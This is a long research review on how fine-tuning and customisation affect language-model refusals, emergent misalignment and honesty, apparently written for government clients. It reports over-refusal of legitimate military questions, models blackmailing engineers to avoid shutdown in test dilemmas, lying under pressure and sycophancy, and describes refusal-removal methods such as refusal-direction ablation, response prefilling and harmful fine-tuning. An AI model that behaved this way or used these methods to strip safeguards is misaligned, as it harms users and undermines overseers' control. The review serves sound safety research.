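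The aligned Llama 2 7B began 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, a refusal is the natural continuation even for a model without safety training. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time, but only 2.1 per cent when it was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore produce good test results by teaching the model little more than to open with a refusal.

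To see how deep the training went, they compared the aligned model with its unaligned, pretrained counterpart at each position k of a harmful answer. The measure is the per-token Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) × ln [ P_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / P_unaligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

Here x is the request, y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. D(k) is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. In both the Llama and Gemma models examined, D(k) was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

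To see why this makes refusals fragile, suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and only answers beginning with "Sure" can be harmful.

| Model | Begins with "Sure" | Then completes the harmful answer | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| After shallow safety training | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| Shallow, then benign fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
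| After deeper safety training | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Deeper, then benign fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Shallow safety training changes only the model's choice of first token. The divergence there is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.22, and it is zero at every later token. The model looks safe, with a chance of harm below 1 per cent. If a client then trains it on thousands of cheerful, helpful answers, and this raises the probability of "Sure" as the first token to 0.40, the chance of harm rises to 38 per cent, although nothing after the first token has changed. With deeper safety training, the same shift leaves the chance of harm at 4 per cent.

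Llama 2's refusals appear to depend partly on the first few tokens of its answers. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time, up from almost never. When it was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the probabilities of its early tokens changed most, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six weight updates. The most convincing evidence comes from a test that limited changes to these early tokens. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries normally raised the attack success rate to 23.4 per cent, but it reached only 3.2 per cent when training kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. This constraint is also a possible remedy.

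However, the opening words of a response don't fully determine whether a model refuses. When Guo and colleagues made their damaged models start with a refusal phrase, one model's rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent, but another's fell only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent, so it often began by refusing and then helped anyway. The focus on opening words also doesn't explain which training data weaken refusal. Answers to maths problems don't begin with apologies either, yet fine-tuning on the maths dataset GSM8K usually did little harm.

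Shallow alignment may also result from particular training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 on the paper's scale with a standard method and 9.0 with a method that introduced the training in stages. Frontier developers' safety training may already reach further into a response than Meta's did for Llama 2.

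### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

The simplest explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites the old. In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested it as a possible reason that models refuse less after fine-tuning on benign data, but did not test it. If forgetting were the cause, an affected model might no longer distinguish a request for a bomb recipe from one for a cake recipe.

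Cao and colleagues tested this with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that computes a score w·h + b, where h is the model's internal state at each token, a long list of numbers. They chose w and b so that the score separated harmful from harmless requests in the original model, then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version.

At the last token of the request, the frozen probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38 per cent of the original separation, against 87 per cent in versions whose refusals held. So the information that a request was harmful was still present, but it had less influence when the model started to answer.

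A probe can find information that the model never uses, so this result alone does not prove what causes the loss. The probe was also less reliable on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the weakened versions kept 84 per cent of the separation at the end of the request. But Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by copying the internal state of the final layer from an undamaged model into a damaged one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. They also reversed the damage caused by 100 benign examples with only ten safety examples, returning the ASR to zero, which would be unlikely if the model had really lost the distinction.

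Forgetting probably matters more in heavy training. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the same models lost much of their general knowledge along with their refusals.

### Conflict and similarity

Another explanation looks at individual training examples. For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the weights so that the desired answer becomes more likely. Some harmless examples may happen to push the weights the way harmful examples would. Researchers can measure this with the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

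cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A value near 1 means the harmless example pushes the model in almost the same direction as harmful training, and so conflicts with its safety training. If this conflict were the main cause, a client could screen out the conflicting examples and train safely on the rest.

Guo and colleagues tried that. They ranked Alpaca examples by conflict in two ways and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 least conflicting. The ordinary model still went from 6.2 per cent to 52.7 per cent under one ranking and 66.7 per cent under the other, compared with 76.2 per cent for a random 100. The two versions with extra safety training started at zero and ended between 54 and 71 per cent. In one case the least conflicting examples even did more damage than random ones. Screening helped a little in most cases, then, but nowhere near enough. (The least conflicting examples in Alpaca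 may still conflict somewhat, so the test does not rule out a contribution.)

The damage may also depend on how much the new data resemble the data used for safety training, a link Cao and colleagues attribute to Hsiung and others. This is somewhat plausible, because broad instruction datasets such as Alpaca look more like the conversations in which a model learns to refuse than medical questions do. But developers seldom publish their safety data, so an outside contractor cannot measure the resemblance for a commercial model.

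Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human answers with answers the model had written itself. Training on these did far less damage, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before training. Fine-tuning itself is therefore mostly harmless, and the damage comes from teaching the model to give answers it would not already have given.

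That fits the results on over-refusal, since a helpful answer to a request the model would have refused is about as different as possible from its usual output. It may also explain why narrow exam questions do little harm, but it doesn't explain the OLMo result.

### Do larger models hold up better?

Most of these models are much smaller than frontier models. The largest that Cao and colleagues tested has 32 billion weights. In the Qwen3 family, the highest attack success rate after benign LoRA training was 33.7 per cent for the 8-billion-weight model, 35.8 per cent for the 14-billion and 21.9 per cent for the 32-billion. Size may help a little, but three models from one developer are not enough to show a trend.

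A model's size offers little protection against deliberate removal of its refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier attacks that cut refusals of unsafe instructions to about 1 per cent in models including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 training examples. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) extends this kind of attack to 16 models, including three closed ones from the Gemini and GPT families. The attack used full fine-tuning on the open models because LoRA could not shift the refusals of some of them. Deliberate attacks show that fine-tuning can remove refusals, but a government client wants to know how likely this is to happen by accident. For closed models, the GPT-3.5 Turbo results are useful evidence on that question, but they are three years old.

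The choice of starting model also matters. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 1.1 7B on the same three harmless tasks. Training on dialogue summaries raised Llama 2's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent, and training on database queries raised it to 15.4 per cent. Gemma's ASR started at 1.8 per cent and did not exceed 2.9 per cent after training on any of the tasks.

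Models that reason before answering are harder to judge. Cao and colleagues tried a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, but left it out of their main comparison because instruction-style training almost stopped it from writing out its reasoning. With less written reasoning to check, the model is also harder to oversee.

### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all the results so far come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy example answers. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer to a problem is right. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this method leaves refusal behaviour largely intact.

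Their reasoning starts from the usual training goal, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each type of answer r by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), where g(r) is the chance that such an answer is correct, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If s(r) is the chance that the answer is safe, the overall safety rate can change by at most:

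|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

The covariance and the average are computed over the original model's answers. If correctness in maths is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Their measurements seem consistent with this. Across five sets of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning on maths or code and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training. But the average makes reinforcement learning look better than it is, because it includes models that were already unsafe before training. One maths model gave harmful answers to 62.6 per cent of the largest test set before training and 38.0 per cent after it.

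The fairest comparison is between three fine-tuned versions of the same aligned model, Qwen2.5 32B. On a test set of 1,000 requests, the original model gave harmful answers 9.9 per cent of the time. The rate reached 15.7 per cent in the version trained by reinforcement learning, and 27.5 and 50.3 per cent in two supervised versions released by other groups. The training data were not matched, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Still, reinforcement learning appears to weaken refusal less than supervised training does.

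Whether refusal behaviour survives further fine-tuning depends on what the training rewards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI studied the worst case by rewarding its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities on standard tests. A government client would not reward compliance with unsafe requests, but it might well reward a model for answering analysts' questions, including many that the base version refuses, and then safety and reward would no longer be independent.

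### Medical and military data

Among professional subjects, medicine has the most reassuring results. Fine-tuning on MedQA did not raise the ASR by ten points in any of Cao and colleagues' 24 LoRA runs with that dataset. But those runs used exam-style questions with definite answers. A health agency that trained a model on open-ended conversations about dangerous pathogens might get results closer to Alpaca's.

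FitzGerald and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B, a military-tuned model made from it, on 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans. All the questions were legitimate for a soldier to ask. The original model refused 97.0 per cent of them and the military version 96.7 per cent. On 1,500 similar questions generated by other models, they refused 78.5 and 77.4 per cent respectively.

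So refusals can survive military fine-tuning almost unchanged, but in this case they were refusals the client wanted to remove. The test set was not designed to include truly harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the model still refused those. Training on military subject matter evidently did not fix this model's over-refusal. A developer would have to train against the refusals directly, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues, the effects of that kind of harmless training carried over the most to harmful requests.

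## Can some refusals be removed while the rest stay?

A government client usually wants to remove some refusals and keep others. It might want the model to explain to an analyst how a terrorist group makes its bombs, but still refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent. Whether a developer can do this depends on how refusal works inside the model.

The evidence points to a large shared part in a model's refusals, with some separate rules attached for topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. This makes the client's request to remove only some refusals difficult but probably not impossible. To the extent that refusals draw on the same general reluctance, training that loosens it for military questions should loosen it everywhere, so a model retrained to discuss explosives should also become readier to write a scam email. Where a refusal depends on a separate rule, a developer could edit that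 rule and leave the others alone.

### One direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took a model's average internal state over a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible internal states. This one direction seemed to control refusal in the chat models the researchers tested. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed r from the models' internal states. When the researchers added r, the models refused harmless instructions.

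Averaging over many kinds of harmful request will bring out what they share and hide what is specific to each, so that result may be weaker evidence for a single disposition than it looks.

Later work did find more structure in refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. A model can therefore stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful internally, which matches what Cao and colleagues found after benign fine-tuning.

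Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) come closest to the client's question in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, because they sorted refusals by kind. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The kinds included refusals of hate speech, of help with crimes and of requests too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the kinds of refusal overlap but are not identical.

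Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as legal disclaimers or confused replies. Removing a direction was more selective. Removing a single direction usually undid less than a fifth of the refusals in a test set covering all the kinds of refusal, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 undid between 70 and 87 per cent. The researchers conclude that refusals share a common core but also have features specific to a subject or style. They make no claim about much larger models, whose refusals may be more separate.

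Some evidence favours separate rules more clearly. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a way to edit a model's weights so that it refuses a chosen category of harm. In most of the 30 combinations of model and category, the edited model refused 10 per cent or less of benign requests. But this method adds refusals, which may well be easier than removing one without affecting the others.

These categories all sort requests by topic, but the client often wants to distinguish between people. A question about nerve agents may be appropriate from a defence scientist but alarming from a stranger, and nothing in the work on directions shows that models have separate refusals for different kinds of user. To make that distinction, the model would need some indication of who is asking.

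An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that such a sign could help to contain the change. The researchers inserted alarming keywords into harmless requests. When the keywords always came at the start, the trained model complied with no more than 17 per cent of truly harmful requests, apparently because it had learned only to discount words in a predictable place. A client might get the same effect by putting a fixed header on every authorised request. The study did not test a header, though, and anyone who learned the wording could type it.

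### Refusal rates on military questions

FitzGerald and colleagues ran their 221 veteran-written questions on 31 public models as well as their own. The results vary enormously.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
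| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so a soldier would meet fewer refusals in ordinary use. Newer models have also replaced most of the models tested. Even so, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 11 times as many questions as GPT-5.2, and both came from developers that invest heavily in safety training. Such training evidently doesn't have to make a model refuse soldiers. But the results don't show whether the models that answered more were better at recognising legitimate requests or laxer about everything.

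FitzGerald's team then tried to lower the refusal rate of EdgeRunner 20B, the military model that had refused almost everything. They used an automated method that weakens the refusal direction in the model's weights, without training on new examples. The method produced versions ranging from barely changed to badly damaged.

| Military questions answered | Refusals of non-military harmful requests | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
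|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +0.1% |
| 29.6% | 87% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | 4% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Average performance fell little when the model answered about 70 per cent of the questions, but it fell a lot when the model answered more than 90 per cent. Some individual scores fell by more than the average. The version that answered 69.5 per cent scored 13 per cent lower on TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, while its school maths score barely changed.

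The column for non-military requests is the most direct evidence on the two views of refusal. In the second row, military answers have risen about ninefold while other refusals have fallen only from 95 to 87 per cent, so the model seems to lose its refusals of legitimate military questions first. This is a little encouraging, because it suggests a developer could stop there and keep most of the other refusals. But a client is unlikely to be satisfied with a model that answers only 30 per cent of military questions, and by the time it answers 70 per cent, it has also lost many refusals that military users did not ask to remove.

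This test may be unfairly pessimistic. The software measured its progress on the non-military requests, so it was optimised to reduce those refusals. A method that targeted military questions and penalised the loss of other refusals might separate the two kinds of refusal better.

FitzGerald and colleagues consider the losses at high answer rates unacceptable. They recommend giving a military model its own complete post-training, without the safety data that causes such refusals. They also say developers should keep many safety behaviours in military models and remove only those that obstruct a mission. A developer who follows both recommendations has to decide which refusal examples to put back. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the company's earlier report on the model, says its models must respect the laws of armed conflict and rules of engagement. A model that never refuses could not respect these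 limits if a user asked for help with an unlawful attack.

### Emergent misalignment

Refusals are only part of the good conduct a client needs to keep. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model on one narrow task could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds new ones.

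The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for ordinary help and the answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. In some of these answers, the fine-tuned model said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

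Three comparison models help to show what causes this:

- Models trained on secure code, in reply to the same kind of request, did not become broadly misaligned.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not either, if the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but showed no comparable misalignment elsewhere.

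The model trained on unexplained insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. So a model can lose either its refusals or its other good conduct without losing both. Training refusals away for a client probably won't produce a model that praises Nazis, but an unchanged refusal rate doesn't prove that the rest of the model is unchanged.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content. Writing code with a security hole is malicious when the code is slipped into a beginner's program, but not when it is written for a security class. Training on the malicious version seems to strengthen a model's general tendency to play a malicious character.

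#### Replications and rival explanations

Other teams soon produced the effect by training models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. It also appears in larger open models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

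There is decent evidence that the change has a simple form inside the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a single "misalignment direction" in a 14-billion-parameter model. Adding it to the aligned model made up to 50 per cent of answers misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model took the effect away. Another team found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal feature resembling a "toxic persona".

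*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training erodes the safety training and exposes the behaviour underneath. This can't be the full explanation, because Betley's team trained a pretrained model with no safety training, and insecure code still made it far more misaligned than secure code did.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found the effect without any malicious material. They trained a 27-billion-weight model on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, graded by how wrong they were. After training on mildly wrong maths answers, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 per cent of the time. After training on the most absurd ones, it did so over 60 per cent of the time. The researchers think the damage comes from training a model to assert what it still represents internally as false.

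Researchers still disagree about how robust these findings are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow training, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. For instance, a handful of good examples seemed to cure it at once, but the researchers then found that differences in answer length explained most of the cure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's answers after narrow training from its internal states beforehand, so the starting model matters as well as the new data. The effect seems real, since so many teams have produced it, but the figures of 20 and 50 per cent are not forecasts for a different model with different data.

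### Training for authorised military work

At first sight, the comparison models are encouraging for government clients. A defence department's training examples would show an official asking an open question for a lawful purpose and getting a competent answer. They would resemble the teaching examples much more than the original insecure code, because the department would not be training the model to harm the user in secret. Stating the purpose in the training examples looks like an easy and sensible precaution.

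But the teaching examples were less safe than they looked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added text resembling the training examples, with a remark about preparing class materials and a note that the request was "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. One answer, to a question that did not mention code or security, was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same added text. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent, so the problem does not affect every model.

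This matters a great deal for government versions, because their users will nearly always be working in the setting used in the training examples. If those examples include a statement that the user is a cleared officer on a lawful mission, many real requests will include one too. A standard test with everyday questions could then find no problems, even though the model misbehaves when officials use it.

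Diluting the bad examples doesn't solve this either. When Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. But when instructed to format its answers like code, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

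Accurate answers to military questions are not bad examples in this sense, so a client that trains a model only on those may face little risk. The risk is greater with data that agencies can use lawfully but that would look malicious without its context, such as working malware or messages meant to deceive an adversary.

Training a model on classified facts may cause a subtler problem, because some will contradict the public record it learned from. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish training on a true correction from training on a falsehood. They tested 12 invented changes to recent events. For 11, examples that described a coherent world in which the new fact was true did less harm than examples written under an order to assert it. Content filters flagged at most 2.2 per cent of either kind. An agency that wants to correct a model should therefore probably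 supply the background along with the new fact, though nobody has published a test of this with real classified facts.

### Training that carries over well

Training on one behaviour can also affect others in ways that help a developer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, such as one where the model can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials across three such tests.

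Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, brought the rate close to zero. This dataset had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, and it also gave the best overall result on a separate alignment audit.

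Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite it to fit when the data was being prepared. Without that step the rate was 19 per cent. In other experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which matters to anyone planning to train the model again.

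Anthropic evaluated its own methods on its own models, using fictional dilemmas. The most obvious method, training on dilemmas like those in the test, also generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues found the same pattern. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved test scores but not the results of held-out audits. They succeeded by trying many datasets and keeping the best. Good generalisation is therefore possible, but a contractor should not expect it from a first attempt.

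None of these experiments tried to remove a refusal, but they suggest that training examples for a government version should explain why the model may answer one request and must refuse another, rather than only show it answering. Joad and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Kim and Kim, who found that training on the reasons for refusing, instead of on stock refusals, reduced refusals of harmless requests and preserved safety.

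### Retraining or a written policy

A client could also leave the weights unchanged and add a written policy to the base version's instructions, which the model receives with every request. (The model normally doesn't receive the usage policy.) The client might write that users of this network are cleared analysts who may ask about explosives and foreign weapons, and that the model must still refuse to help design a biological weapon.

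Such a policy can draw the distinctions that retraining tends to blur, including those between users. For example, an agency can write one policy for its medical staff and another for its targeting officers. An inspector can read the policy. Deleting the policy restores the model's original behaviour, so it cannot cause the lasting side effects of fine-tuning.

The evidence that models can use a policy well is indirect but fairly good. In the rewriting step of the Anthropic experiments, Claude applied a written text it was given. However, Claude had already been trained to behave broadly as the constitution describes. A military policy would require a model to do things its training discourages, and a model that refuses 95 per cent of military questions may keep refusing many of them regardless of its instructions.

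The opposite failure is that the model follows its instructions too readily. Kutasov and colleagues mention that the Claude 4 models were more susceptible to harmful instructions from whoever deploys them. If a model accepts any text that describes its users as cleared analysts, it will accept that text even when it is false, so the operator has to control who can edit the policy. Fine-tuning doesn't remove this danger and may add to it. Dubiński's team found that harmless instructions, such as one telling the model to be direct and honest, led to misaligned answers from versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, but not from the original.

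It makes sense to try the written policy first. A client could run the military questions and a set of truly harmful ones on the unchanged model, with and without the policy, and retrain only if the model still refuses too many legitimate questions. FitzGerald and colleagues' benchmark could supply the military questions, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Whether retraining is needed probably depends on the developer, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused far less often than GPT-5.2.

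Anthropic has studied another option in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It confines dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, to separate modules that an operator can switch on or off. A public version without those modules would have less of this knowledge to reveal, so its safety would depend less on refusals. Developers have to build the modules in during pre-training, so this option can't help with models that agencies already have.

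## Does honesty survive customisation?

Fine-tuning can make a model less honest without changing how often it refuses harmful requests, so testing only refusals can miss the problem. In one of the best-controlled studies, five models trained to sound friendlier made more factual errors and agreed with more of their users' mistakes, but refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Most research on fine-tuning checks only refusals. The experiments with Alpaca, the work on refusal directions and the veterans' military questions all measure whether a model answers, not whether its answer is true. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training for warmth also makes models easier to talk into harmful answers. That finding is about refusal too, although it comes from research on friendliness.

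The studies that do measure honesty mostly use small open models.

### Four things people call honesty

| Property | Example of failure | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Gives the wrong date for a missile test | Questions with known answers |
| Admitting uncertainty | Describes a weapon that does not exist | Unanswerable questions, or a comparison of confidence with accuracy |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Accepts an analyst's wrong guess | The same question with and without a wrong guess attached |
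| Not deceiving users or overseers | Calls a product safe after learning that it is not | The same question asked neutrally and under pressure |

Accuracy is not strictly a form of honesty, but researchers and developers often treat a high score on factual questions as evidence of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *The MASK Benchmark*.

MASK compares a model's belief B, its statement S and the truth T. A model is inaccurate when B differs from T. It lies when S differs from B and the aim is to make someone believe S. To find B, the testers ask about a fact three times in neutral terms and look for a consistent answer. To find S, they put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. A second model then labels which version of the fact each reply gives. Its labels matched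 human labels in 86.4 per cent of 150 checked examples.

The honesty score is one minus the share of examples in which the model lies, and evasive replies don't count as lies. In early 2025 the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Developers have since replaced both models, but the pattern across the 27 models tested may still matter. Those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a client can't assume that a more capable base version lies less.

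MASK tests honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with the beliefs it expresses in response to neutral prompts, so it can miss falsehoods introduced by customisation. If fine-tuning changes what the model believes, its statements change too, and a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood gets a perfect honesty score. To detect this, a tester would also need to compare the customised model's neutral answers with the base version's.

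### Teaching a model new facts

Classified reports consist largely of facts that a commercial model has never seen, and training on them can damage its existing knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

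The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula fits the results well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same for unknown facts. If half the examples are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6 per cent when the model has learned only the known half, falling to 36.4 per cent when it has learned everything.

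In the worst case, researchers trained a model only on facts it didn't know, and continued until it had memorised them. It then correctly answered 55.8 per cent of questions whose answers it had previously known very well, compared with 95.6 per cent when the researchers stopped training early.

The suggested remedy is to stop training early, but this works because the model has not yet learned most of the new facts, which were presumably why the agency wanted to train it. The experiments used PaLM 2, an old model, and trivia questions, so the figures won't apply to an agency's model. Still, an agency would probably do better to give the model the relevant documents with each question than to train it to remember them.

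Customisation may also create a security problem. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work in which newly learned names became more likely to appear in answers to unrelated questions. If one of those names were a classified code name, a wrong answer could also leak it.

### Confidence and "I don't know"

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Researchers usually measure the shortfall as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence and compute:

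ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right. Its ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10, and all of the error comes from the answers that a user would trust most.

The commercial base version is probably overconfident even before it is customised. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 per cent but also raised calibration error by 13.1 per cent.

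Specialist training can make this worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version was more overconfident on both tests. It was also slightly worse at choosing the right definition of a medical term (74.1 against 76.1 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance) and clearly worse at recognising whether a term was jargon (53.1 against 58.8 per cent). Of the 368 terms that only the medical version got wrong, 367 were ordinary words that it took for jargon. This is only one model, and another medical model might do better. But medicine had the most reassuring results on refusal, so a good refusal score evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration.

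Fine-tuning can also stop a model from admitting ignorance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained models on sets of factual and medical questions, then asked them unanswerable questions. A useful score is the rate at which a model declines unanswerable questions minus the rate at which it declines answerable ones, so that a model that says "I don't know" to everything gets no credit. After training on general factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined questions about invented concepts only 13.8 percentage points more often than questions about real ones.

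However, the fine-tuned model still represented the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Probes trained on the original model's internal states could separate the two in the fine-tuned model, and about 60 steps of further training restored much of the lost honesty. Cao and colleagues found something very similar for harmful requests.

When a client wants fewer refusals, training that rewards an answer every time discourages the model from saying "I don't know" as well as "I can't help with that". A developer who removes over-refusal should check that the model still says it doesn't know when it has no basis for an answer.

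### Training for a friendly manner

The study of friendlier models is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers fine-tuned four open models and GPT-4o on real conversations between people and chatbots, after having the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They used only 1,617 conversations, according to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

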